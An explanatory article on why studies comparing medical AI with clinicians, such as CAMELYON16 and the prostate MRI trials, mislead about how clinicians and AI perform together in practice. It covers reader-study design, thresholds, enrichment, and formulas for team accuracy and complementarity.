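# Why human-versus-AI benchmark comparisons mislead about deployed team performance

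## The AI alone, the clinician alone and the two together

Hospitals and screening programmes use artificial intelligence (AI) to help clinicians interpret X-rays, tissue slides and written case histories. Researchers often judge such a system by giving it a fixed set of past cases, giving the same cases to doctors, and comparing the scores. In most clinics, though, a doctor works with the system, and their joint result can differ from both scores. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, set 50 US physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-4 working alone earned a median score of 92%. The physicians who could consult it scored 76%, and those who had only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. (The percentages are marks for diagnostic reasoning,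 so 92% does not mean that GPT-4 named the right disease in 92% of cases.)

### Four quantities

The headline claim that an AI "matches doctors" can conflate four different measures. Standalone performance is how well the AI does when researchers score its output with no human involved. Unassisted performance is how well clinicians do without the AI. Assisted performance is how well clinicians do when they see the AI's output, usually in an experiment. Deployed team performance is how well clinicians and AI do together on real patients in routine care. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the AI alone scored 92%, unassisted physicians 74% and assisted physicians 76%. The trial did not measure deployed team performance, because the physicians worked from prepared summaries, had no patient to question and gave answers that did not affect anyone's treatment.

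Unassisted performance depends on normal practice. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram, as standard in many European programmes. An AI that equals one radiologist has therefore not yet equalled the programme, which has a second radiologist and often a procedure for settling disagreements.

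The gap between assisted and deployed performance is easier to overlook, since both involve a human and a machine. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written by staff at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, explains why experiments differ from clinical practice. Experimenters typically show readers an image with or without the AI's output, and leave out the patient history, other tests and other scans that a physician would often have. This isolates the effect of the software, but the scores reveal little about how good clinicians are in absolute terms. If radiologists find 85% of the cancers in such an experiment, a hospital should not expect to find 85% of the cancers in its own patients. The difference between the aided and unaided scores is a better guide, though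 it too may change once clinicians are busy or have used the system for a year.

### Better than no tool, or better than either party

Augmentation means that the clinician with AI does better than the clinician alone. Complementarity, the harder standard, means that the clinician with AI does better than either the clinician or the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call complementarity "synergy", as does much of the literature.

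The definitions are short enough to write out. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses H for the human's own judgment, A for the AI's, F for the final decision of the two together and X for the truth. Augmentation is then

Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X),

where Pr stands for probability, and complementarity requires in addition that

Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

Suppose that clinicians alone reach the right diagnosis in 70 of 100 cases and the AI alone in 80. A team that gets 76 right shows augmentation without complementarity, because it beats the clinicians but not the AI. A team that gets 84 right shows both. If the AI alone got only 60 right, any team that beat the clinicians would also beat the AI. The distinction therefore matters only when the AI alone outperforms the clinicians, which is the situation that favourable headlines describe.

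Measuring augmentation shows whether the tool is better than no tool, and Vaccaro and colleagues regard this as the useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a review, likewise treats clinicians with AI against clinicians without it as the comparison that usually matters. That comparison is sensible for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but it does not show whether the human improves on the machine. However well its clinicians do, a study cannot show complementarity unless it also scores the AI alone on the same cases.

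Complementarity also depends on which cases are tested and how errors are counted. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as the team making less error than either the human or the AI alone on the same task and dataset, or L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI)), where L is the amount of error. A team could meet this condition at one hospital and fail it at another. It could also find more cancers than either the clinician or the AI alone but raise more false alarms than either, and whether it then meets the condition depends on how the two kinds of mistake are weighted.

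### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a reader (a doctor, an AI or a team) flags as having it. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the disease. The counts below are invented, except for the cancer rate in the screening column. That rate is about 50 in 10,000 examinations, which Sossavi and colleagues give as typical of European programmes that invite women every two years. The other column is an enriched test set, which has far more disease than real practice.

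| | Ordinary screening | Enriched test set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women with cancer, flagged | 40 | 80 |
| Women with cancer, missed | 10 | 20 |
| Women without cancer, flagged | 398 | 4 |
| Women without cancer, cleared | 9,552 | 96 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 96% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 9% | 95% |

The reader is equally good in both columns. In the test set a flag is almost always correct (80 of 84), while in screening about one flag in eleven is (40 of 438). Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 199 to 1 in screening, so even a 4% error rate among them produces 398 false alarms. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide, because someone who cleared every woman in the screening column without looking would be right 99.5% of the time.

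Most AI systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity). The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

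An AUC lets researchers compare systems before anyone has chosen a threshold. But a clinic has to choose one, and two systems with the same AUC can send very different numbers of healthy people for further tests. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, therefore recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside the ROC curve, and basing them on an explicit decision by the person reading the image, such as whether to recall the patient.

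### How a reader study works

Most figures for AI-assisted performance come from reader studies, in which clinicians ("readers") judge a fixed set of past cases whose true diagnosis the researchers know. Usually, many readers examine the same cases, once with the AI and once without. Having every reader examine every case gives the study the most statistical power for a given number of cases. The number of readers matters as much as the number of cases, because a handful of radiologists from one clinic may share training and habits that others lack.

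The researchers first need a reference standard, the diagnosis they will count as correct when scoring answers. It may come from a biopsy, a laboratory test, later scans or the opinion of other clinicians, who the FDA advises should not also be readers in the study. No reference standard is perfect. If nobody followed up a patient whose first scan looked normal, a cancer may have gone unrecorded, and a reader who spots it will be scored as raising a false alarm. If the standard is a panel's opinion, neither the clinicians nor the AI can score higher than the panel.

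In a cross-over design, researchers randomly split the cases into two groups. In the first session, a reader sees group A without the AI and group B with it, and in the second session the groups are swapped. A washout period separates the sessions so that readers can forget the images, and the FDA recommends that it last at least four weeks. Because each session contains both kinds of reading, the effect of an unusually good or bad day largely cancels out of the comparison.

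The alternative is a sequential design, in which the reader gives an answer, immediately sees the AI's marks, and may then revise the answer. This removes the need for a washout and reduces the random variation between sessions, but it also gives the reader a second look at the case, and the extra time alone might improve the answer. Readers who know that help is coming may also be less careful the first time, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. As a remedy, the FDA suggests withholding the AI on some randomly chosen cases and not telling the reader which ones until after the first answer.

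Researchers enrich test sets with cancer cases because a set drawn from ordinary screening would need thousands of images to contain enough of them. As Petrick and colleagues point out, a change in the proportion of diseased cases does not by itself alter sensitivity, specificity or AUC. But human readers who notice that cancer is common in the set may start to call more images suspicious, which can alter these measures. The FDA calls this context bias. An AI with a fixed threshold does not adjust in this way, so enrichment can distort the clinicians' score without affecting the AI's. Some studies also enrich with difficult cases, and if the AI helps most with those, the measured benefit will exceed the benefit in ordinary practice. Whatever cases a study uses, its readers also know that no patient's care depends on their answers.

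### Where the AI sits in the workflow

The same software can fill several roles, including that of second reader, a term with two meanings. In the FDA's usage, a clinician reads the image unaided, then sees the AI's marks and reconsiders. In European breast screening, the AI usually replaces one of the two radiologists, and its result counts as a separate reading. Programmes then need a rule for disagreements. Sossavi and colleagues found that in most studies of this arrangement, another radiologist reviews disputed cases, while in a few, the woman is recalled if either the AI or the radiologist flags the image. This either-positive rule catches every cancer that either reader catches, but it also keeps every false alarm from both.

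A concurrent aid shows its marks or scores while the clinician reads. It affects the decision only through what the clinician does with that information, so standalone performance is least informative in this role.

Triage software sorts cases, which in emergency care may only mean moving an urgent scan up the queue. In breast screening, it can determine how many radiologists, if any, look at a mammogram. Some of the schemes that Sossavi and colleagues describe automatically clear the lowest-scoring examinations, and some also automatically recall the highest-scoring women.

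An autonomous reader issues a result that no clinician checks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one that screens people with diabetes for retinal damage. In breast screening, the Berlin company Vara obtained EU clearance for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. Such a system is autonomous only for the patients it clears, and the outcome for everyone else still depends on a radiologist. Among the patients it clears, its standalone performance is the performance of the service, and a cancer it misses gets no second look until symptoms appear or the next screening.

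### What each kind of evidence can show

A head-to-head study measures the AI's standalone performance and the clinicians' unassisted performance on the same cases. It does not measure how they perform together, which is why Sánchez excluded studies that tested algorithms on stored data without clinicians. If we know how often the AI and the clinicians err and whether they err on the same cases, we can calculate which team results are possible, but not which will occur.

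Reader studies and randomized trials with written cases measure augmentation under controlled conditions. They also measure complementarity if they score the AI alone. Other experiments deliberately give clinicians wrong advice to see how readily they follow it. The experimenters choose how often the AI is wrong, so the results cannot be converted directly into a number of patients harmed.

Prospective studies follow new patients, but not all of them test the clinician and the AI together. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* sets out six stages of evidence. In the fourth, the AI may run silently on current patients without influencing their care, which tests the software in its intended setting but not the team. The fifth stage is the first to require that the output inform a live decision or measurably affect clinicians or their work, and the sixth requires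 results in patients, services or costs. The most informative prospective trials randomly assign patients to care with or without AI, and so test the whole arrangement, including the rule for disagreements. In cancer screening, they also need years of follow-up, because a tumour that both the radiologist and the AI missed doesn't appear in that day's results. It may show up later as an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next is due.

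Records of routine use come closest to measuring deployed team performance. They include the hurried clinicians and unusual patients that experiments leave out, and they can cover a long enough period to show whether clinicians' unaided performance declines after months of working with AI. But a clinic's patients, staff or equipment may also change after it installs an AI, so without random assignment it is hard to tell how much of any change in results the software caused.

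## Studies that set AI against experts

Researchers can get the human score in a head-to-head study by recruiting clinicians to read the cases afresh or by looking up what the original doctors decided. Recruits all work under the same conditions, but those conditions may differ from a clinic's. The original decisions come from real practice, but they also determined who had a biopsy, so they helped create the record that researchers now score them against. Other choices, such as how much time the readers get and where researchers set the AI's threshold, can change which side scores higher.

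### Time limits and CAMELYON16

CAMELYON16 was a research competition in 2015 and 2016 to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Entrants trained algorithms on 270 scanned tissue slides from two Dutch hospitals. The organisers tested the algorithms on another 129 slides, 49 of which contained cancer. They asked 11 pathologists to judge the same 129 slides in about two hours, with no penalty for taking longer. Another pathologist had no time limit and took about 30 hours.

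| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 pathologists, about two hours (mean) | 0.810 | 62.8% | 98.5% |
| One pathologist, no time limit | 0.966 | 93.8% | 98.7% |
| Best algorithm | 0.994 | | |

The best algorithm far outperformed the time-pressed panel, whose best member reached an AUC of 0.884, but the organisers judged the leading algorithms only comparable to the pathologist who took 30 hours.

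Small deposits account for most of the difference. The hurried pathologists caught 92.9% of the cases with a metastasis at least 2 mm across, but only 38.3% of those with nothing larger than a micrometastasis (between 0.2 and 2 mm). With less than a minute per slide, a person cannot search all of the tissue at high magnification, while an algorithm processes the whole slide. The organisers defended the limit as realistic after testing it with four other pathologists, and 14 minutes a slide is certainly not routine. But a pathologist in a clinic can spend longer on a doubtful slide, or order a special stain that makes tumour cells stand out. The organisers used such a stain to settle the diagnosis of difficult slides, but the competing pathologists did not have it. Time may not explain the whole gap, because the unhurried reader was only one person and worked on a screen, while the panel used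 microscopes.

Using AUC may also have helped the algorithms. An algorithm scores each slide on a fine scale, whereas the pathologists chose among five ratings from "definitely normal" to "definitely tumor". If a reader uses only the two end ratings, the ROC curve becomes two straight lines meeting at one point, and the area under it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the hurried panel that average is 0.807, almost the same as its reported AUC. The pathologists apparently made firm decisions on most slides, as their job requires, but doing so does not raise AUC.

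### Which human is the opponent

McKinney and colleagues (2020) published the best-known comparison in breast screening, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*. They tested an AI on a representative set of mammograms from the UK and an enriched set from the US, and compared its results with the decisions radiologists had made in practice. The AI reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points in the US and 1.2 in the UK, and false negatives by 9.4 and 2.7 points. In a separate experiment, it outperformed all six participating radiologists, with an AUC 11.5 points above their average.

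The UK gains are relative to the first of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Against the programme's joint decision, the AI was only non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. McKinney and colleagues also simulated using the AI as the second reader. They estimated that the programme's accuracy would remain non-inferior and that the human second reader's workload would fall by 88%. The simulation reused decisions that radiologists had made without the AI, so it could not show how they would have responded to its output.

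PI-CAI, an international project on detecting prostate cancer with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), compared one AI with two sets of radiologist readings. For the first set, the project recruited 62 radiologists to read scans online. The review *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* reports that the AI had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.86, and that the AI found 6.8% more of the significant cancers at equal specificity. The second set came from routine practice, where radiologists worked in multidisciplinary teams. The researchers could not show that the AI was non-inferior to these readings, according to The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI*. Diagnostic Imaging (2024) also noted a limitation of the first comparison, which was that the recruited radiologists read the scans in a controlled online setting and not at their own workstations.

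*AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested an AI on 252 patients from six UK sites. Radiologists in routine practice, supported by a multidisciplinary team, again scored higher, with an AUC of 0.95 against the AI's 0.91. The AI still counted as non-inferior because the researchers had decided to accept a difference of up to 10%. A headline that an AI "matched" radiologists may therefore describe a study in which the AI scored lower.

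### Thresholds and missing diagnoses in a 2026 study

A much larger study tested a successor system, PI-CAI-2B, on scans from three earlier trials. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist*, reports AUCs between 0.84 and 0.89. Among the 476 men from a trial of suspected cancer, the AI agreed with the standard-of-care diagnosis in 83% of cases, compared with 67.4% for unassisted radiologists. The researchers still concluded only that the AI was comparable to standard-of-care readings.

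The radiologists' figure is an estimate for an average reader. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*, the study's protocol, set out how to calculate it from the 62 recruits in the earlier project. Those radiologists had agreed with the diagnosis in 89.5% of cases with significant cancer and 58.1% of cases without. Saha and colleagues weighted these rates by the share of men in the new group who had such a cancer, 30%:

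0.30 × 89.5% + 0.70 × 58.1% = 67.5%.

This is a tenth of a point from the published figure.

The two sides also used different thresholds. Radiologists grade prostate scans from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more counted as positive. That is a cautious rule, which catches most cancers at the price of many false alarms. The AI's threshold was the one that maximised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which gives the two rates equal weight. Since most of the men did not have significant cancer, a cautious rule lowers overall agreement, however skilled the reader. Saha and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated AI systems and 1,000 simulated cases, 30% of them cancers:

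| AUC of the simulated AI | Agreement at the radiologists' specificity | Agreement at the Youden threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 63.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.85 | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 0.99 | 69.9% | 95.1% |

At the radiologists' specificity, even a nearly perfect AI reaches only 69.9%. An AI with an AUC of 0.85, close to the real system's 0.86 in this group, reaches 67.0%, about the same as the average radiologist. Most of the 15.6-point lead could therefore come from the choice of threshold. The test was also easy to pass. Under the protocol, the AI counted as interchangeable with radiologists if the lower end of the confidence interval for its agreement exceeded 62.5%. A mediocre system with an AUC of 0.75 and 70% agreement would have passed, since with 476 patients the lower end would be about 66%. Saha and colleagues chose the Youden threshold only to assess overall agreement, and they advise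 clinics to choose their own.

The researchers had a good reason not to make the more obvious comparison, between the AI and each man's original reading. Men with a clear scan do not usually have a biopsy, and in the three groups 33%, 67% and 59% of patients had no tissue diagnosis or follow-up. Cancers that the radiologists overlooked in these men went unrecorded, so the original readings would appear to have a sensitivity near 100%, which the AI could not beat. Under the protocol, the researchers instead counted a man without a biopsy as free of significant cancer if at least two expert radiologists agreed that he was. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the experts may all miss the same cancer. The researchers in the UK study of 252 patients also assumed that men with a negative scan and no biopsy had no cancer.

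### Enriched sets and the meaning of a positive result

Enrichment raises the positive predictive value even when the reader is no better. If *p* is the share of people who have the disease, a reader with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% has a positive predictive value of

(0.9 × *p*) / (0.9 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)).

This comes to 90% when half the cases are cancers, and to about 5% when 6 in 1,000 are.

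In some real test sets, well over half the cases are cancers. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* compared commercial software with routine readings in 959 patients, 86.5% of whom had significant cancer. Cancer was probably so common partly because the study included only patients who went on to have a biopsy, and men with reassuring scans often do not have one. The radiologists' positive predictive value was 88.7%, but flagging every patient would have achieved 86.5%, and the radiologists cleared only 20.9% of the patients without significant cancer. If they had the same sensitivity and specificity in one of the screening groups studied by Saha and colleagues, where about 4% of men had such a cancer, roughly 5% of their positive results would be correct.

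That arithmetic assumes that readers behave the same way whatever the cancer rate. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this at a US hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while those six missed 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

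Evans and colleagues attribute the difference to the rarity of the disease. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and become less willing to call an ambiguous image suspicious. This should also reduce false alarms, which were lower in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be chance. If this context bias is general, enriched reader studies overstate human sensitivity in screening, and so understate the AI's advantage in finding cancers.

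### The same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

By contrast, an earlier study, *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), found that experienced radiologists performed significantly better on average in the clinic than in the laboratory. Nine radiologists reread screening mammograms that they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them, and the researchers compared their decisions about which women to recall. The radiologists also differed less from one another in the clinic. An AI that only matched their laboratory scores would therefore have performed worse than they did in the clinic.

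Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest as one explanation that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. In their own experiment, they kept the available information as constant as they could. Ten readers from New South Wales, Australia, each reread 200 examinations they had reported in earlier years. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their test answers agreed with their clinical reports at 0.72 to 0.73. A different group, reading one set twice under identical conditions, reached only 0.77, so the test setting itself seems to have reduced agreement only slightly. Sensitivity tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, as Evans and colleagues also found, but the difference was not statistically significant.

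Agreement fell to 0.69 when Soh and colleagues withheld earlier mammograms, which radiologists use to see whether a suspicious patch is new or has looked the same for years. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection of Different Breast* reports that most studies of their effect find that earlier images reduce false positives without affecting sensitivity. Leaving them out of a comparison therefore increases radiologists' false positives, while an AI designed to analyse only the current images is unaffected. Missing patient history can have a similar effect, since a symptom or a previous operation may explain an odd finding.

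The effect of knowing that no patient's care depends on the answer is less clear. In a clinic, an unnecessary recall brings a healthy woman back for more tests, and under Australian standards programmes should keep recalls below 10% at a first screening and 5% at later ones. Readers in an experiment have no such limit and might flag more cases. Soh and colleagues considered this explanation for the higher sensitivity in their test, but flagging more cases would also have lowered specificity, which barely changed. The idea that readers take more care in the clinic also doesn't fit the results of Evans and colleagues, whose radiologists missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real.

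Because there is evidence of bias in both directions, nobody can correct a reader study's results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The bias depends on what readers had in the clinic but not in the laboratory, and on whether the study measures missed cancers or overall accuracy.

### Which images enter the test

Researchers usually discard unusable images before comparing AI with experts. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool for Screening Prostate Needle*, compared an AI with 11 pathologists on 150 biopsy slides from India. The team, which included employees of the software's maker, kept slides with small flaws but excluded those with too little tissue, heavy folding, severe staining problems or large blurred areas. This is reasonable for testing whether the AI recognises cancer on a readable slide, but laboratories still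 receive bad slides. A pathologist can ask for a new section or scan, while software may process the slide anyway and return a wrong answer. The exclusions remove such failures from the AI's error rate.

The AI flagged all 109 malignant slides, while the majority verdict of 11 pathologists missed two. Among the 41 benign slides, the AI raised three false alarms and the pathologists two. Differences of one or two slides are too small to show which was better. The malignant slides were mostly of higher grade, with only four in the lowest of the five grade groups and 38 in the highest. The majority vote was also a stronger opponent than a single average reader, because it cancels out many individual mistakes.

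Two specialists set the reference standard from slides in the ordinary stain, without the additional staining that can settle doubtful cases. The scores for the pathologists and the AI therefore measured agreement with other pathologists. This matters more for grading cancer, where experts often disagree, than for detecting it. The AI assigned the same grade group as the specialists in 57 of the 109 malignant cases and tended to grade higher than they did. Without the patients' later outcomes, it is impossible to tell how many of the 52 disagreements were the AI's mistakes.

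### What a head-to-head study establishes

These studies do show whether an AI can find the diagnostic information in an image at all. The best CAMELYON16 algorithm separated slides with and without metastases almost perfectly, and that result doesn't depend on the two hours the pathologists were given. The slides were new to the algorithm, and special staining had confirmed the diagnoses for the difficult ones. An AI that fails such a test is unlikely to be worth trying on patients.

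These studies are also a good way to compare models. The 32 algorithms in CAMELYON16 had AUCs from 0.556, barely better than guessing, to 0.994, and the 19 best were all deep convolutional networks, which learn from examples what features to look for in an image. Every algorithm was tested on the same slides against the same reference standard, and none could tire or lack patient history that another had. Saha and colleagues planned a similar comparison between PI-CAI-2B, which takes four to seven minutes per scan, and its predecessor, which takes about 30. The results could show a hospital whether the faster model is less accurate.

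Even a fair ranking applies only to the kind of patients in the test. Hall reports that the researchers in the 2026 prostate study also tried PI-CAI-2B at a stricter threshold, with specificity around 90%, in the two screening groups. In the Swedish group it found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists had, but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the British group it found a similar number of cancers and reduced unnecessary biopsies by over 19%. The researchers recommend that each site validate the system on its own patients and keep monitoring it.

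MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation* (2026) reports that another international trial has since begun testing whether AI can match expert radiologists on prostate MRI. Studying new patients can avoid some of the problems of using old records, especially if patients with clear scans are also followed up.

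## Why the accuracy of a team does not follow from the accuracy of its members

Even a fair comparison of an AI with clinicians does not show how accurate they will be together. Suppose that a clinician is right in 80 of 100 cases and an AI in 90, and that the clinician always keeps an answer they agree on. If the clinician is also wrong in all ten cases the AI gets wrong, both are right in 80 cases and at least one is right in 90. The team can then score anything from 80% to 90%, so it cannot beat the AI alone. If they are never wrong on the same case, both are right in only 70 cases, but at least one is right in all 100, so the team can score anything from 70% to 100%. Readers cannot tell which situation applies from a study that reports only the two individual scores.

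### Rescued errors and lost answers

Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. Let *r* be the probability that the assisted clinician is right when the AI is right, and *w* the probability that the assisted clinician is right when the AI is wrong, which is the catch rate. Team accuracy is then

*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*.

This formula holds for any team, because it only adds up two kinds of correct answer. The clinician's unaided accuracy is not in the formula and matters only through its effect on *r* and *w*. That effect can both help and hurt the team, since a confident expert may catch more of the AI's errors but also overrule more of its correct answers.

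Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and a clinician who reviews its answers ends up right in 92% of the cases the AI gets right and 30% of the cases it gets wrong. In 1,000 cases, the AI gives 900 correct answers, of which the clinician keeps 828 and changes 72 to wrong ones. The clinician also corrects 30 of the AI's 100 errors, so the team is right in 858 cases, or 85.8%. If the clinician scores 80% alone, working with the AI adds almost six points, but the team still scores lower than the AI's 90% without review.

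The team beats the AI only if the rescues outnumber the losses:

(1 − *p*) × *w* > *p* × (1 − *r*).

A better AI makes this harder, because it leaves fewer errors to rescue and more correct answers to lose. If *r* stays at 92%, the catch rate needed to break even with the AI rises quickly:

| AI accuracy | Catch rate needed to match the AI |
|---:|---:|
| 80% | 32% |
| 85% | 45% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 95% | impossible |

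If a clinician wrongly overrides about 8% of an AI's correct answers, the team will be less accurate than the AI alone once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 92.6%, even if the clinician catches every error. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the clinician catches 30% of its errors, the team will do worse than the AI alone when the clinician overrides more than about 1.6% of the AI's correct answers.

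Clinicians may defer more to a better AI, which would raise *r* but could lower *w*. Suppose clinicians keep 98% of the correct answers of a 90%-accurate AI and catch 60% of its errors. The team is then 94.2% accurate. If a new version is 95% accurate, and clinicians still keep 98% of its correct answers but come to rely on it so much that they catch only 10% of its errors, the team's accuracy falls to 93.6%.

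### The same count in seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* derives two conditions for complementarity from the cases in which clinician and AI disagree. Human Correction requires that clinicians who keep their own answer be right more often than wrong. Algorithmic Correction requires the same of clinicians who switch to the AI's answer. If clinicians never abandon an answer they share with the AI, the team is more accurate than either the clinician or the AI alone exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is also more accurate than the clinician, Human Correction is enough, because it then implies Algorithmic Correction. If clinicians sometimes abandon a shared answer, those cases also count, and comparing the team with the AI means counting the rescues and losses described above.

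The paper applies these conditions to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. The AI was real in the spinal and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five. The paper's counts yield the following figures:

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Catch rate | AI errors rescued | Correct AI answers lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
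| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 72 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 414 | 702 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 546 | 360 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 1,199 | 424 |

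All seven teams beat the unaided clinicians, but only three also beat the AI, and in those three the clinicians had been more accurate than the AI to begin with. The paper attributes the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages clinicians from correcting it, but the counts do not fit that explanation well. The knee radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's errors, a higher share than in two of the three successful studies. They did worse than the AI mainly because they rejected good advice. They got 249 cases wrong that the AI had got right, and in 238 of those the radiologist had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it after seeing the AI's correct one. Clinicians in the bleeding study did worse than the AI mainly for the same reason, which accounts for 649 of their 702 losses.

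In 245 of the 1,199 rescues in the colorectal study, the clinician first gave the same wrong answer as the AI and then corrected it. Some of these corrections may have come from a second look at the images alone, so a rescue is not always evidence that the clinician recognized the AI's error.

### Shared evidence and trust

Counting rescues and losses describes a result without explaining it. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, offer a mathematical model of how a person combines an AI's evidence with their own. The question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and the human and the AI each see some clues about which is true. The model has four ingredients:

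- Capability measures how much evidence the human or the AI has, and grows with the number of clues.
- Overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has.
- Awareness is how far the human takes that overlap into account, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).
- Trust is a multiplier on the AI's evidence. At 1 the human gives it full weight, and below 1 the human discounts it.

Someone with capability *c* who decides alone is right with probability Φ(√(*c*/2)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. To decide together with the AI, the human expresses each body of evidence as a number (positive for one answer, negative for the other), multiplies the human number by a weight *a* and the AI number by a weight *b*, adds them and follows the sign of the total. If *h* is the human's capability, *k* the AI's and λ the overlap, team accuracy is

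Φ( (*ah* + *bk*) / √(2(*a*²*h* + *b*²*k* + 2*abk*λ)) ).

The numerator measures how strongly the evidence points towards the truth, and the denominator measures the random noise in that evidence. The λ term is needed because the total counts a misleading clue twice when both parties hold it.

Suppose a human has capability 1, an AI has capability 2, and their overlap is 0.2. If the human ignores the overlap, they give their own evidence a weight of 1 and the AI's evidence a weight equal to their trust in the AI. With trust at 0.25, the fraction is 1.5 / √(2 × 1.325), or about 0.92, which gives an accuracy of 82%.

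| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Human alone | 76.0% |
| AI alone | 84.1% |
| Team, ignoring overlap, trust 0.25 | 82.2% |
| Team, ignoring overlap, trust 1 | 86.2% |
| Team, ideal weights (0.65 for the human, 0.87 for the AI) | 86.3% |

Nearly all of the shortfall comes from giving the AI too little weight. Ignoring the overlap accounts for only a tenth of a point here, because the overlap is small.

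With ideal weights, a team in this model is never less accurate than either party. For a person who ignores overlap, Kong and colleagues divide the combinations of AI capability and overlap into three regions. The team is the most accurate in the complementarity region, the AI alone in the automation region, and the unaided human in the impairment region. With the human capability and overlap above and trust at 0.25, the team is the most accurate only until the AI's own accuracy reaches about 81%, beyond which the AI alone is more accurate. With full trust, that boundary is about 90%.

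A weak AI impairs the team when the share of its clues that the human already holds exceeds 1 minus half the human's trust in it. Suppose the human has capability 1 and full trust, and already holds 90% of the AI's clues. As the AI improves from coin-flipping to about 65% accuracy, the team's accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.1%, because the human counts old evidence twice and the few new clues do not make up for it. The team regains 76% only when the AI reaches about 74%. Lower trust would protect this person, so full trust is not always best.

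Double counting is one way a stronger AI can lower team accuracy, but the drop is small. By the formula, if trust and overlap stay fixed, improving the AI can lower team accuracy only while the AI has less than half the human's capability. Double counting alone therefore cannot explain a decline when an expert-level AI improves. People's behaviour would also have to change, as in the example of the falling catch rate.

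### The model applied to quiz questions

Kong and colleagues estimated their model using data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then answered again after seeing a response from either GPT-4o or Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, limited to exchanges in which the AI recommended a definite option. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% without the AI to 82% with it.

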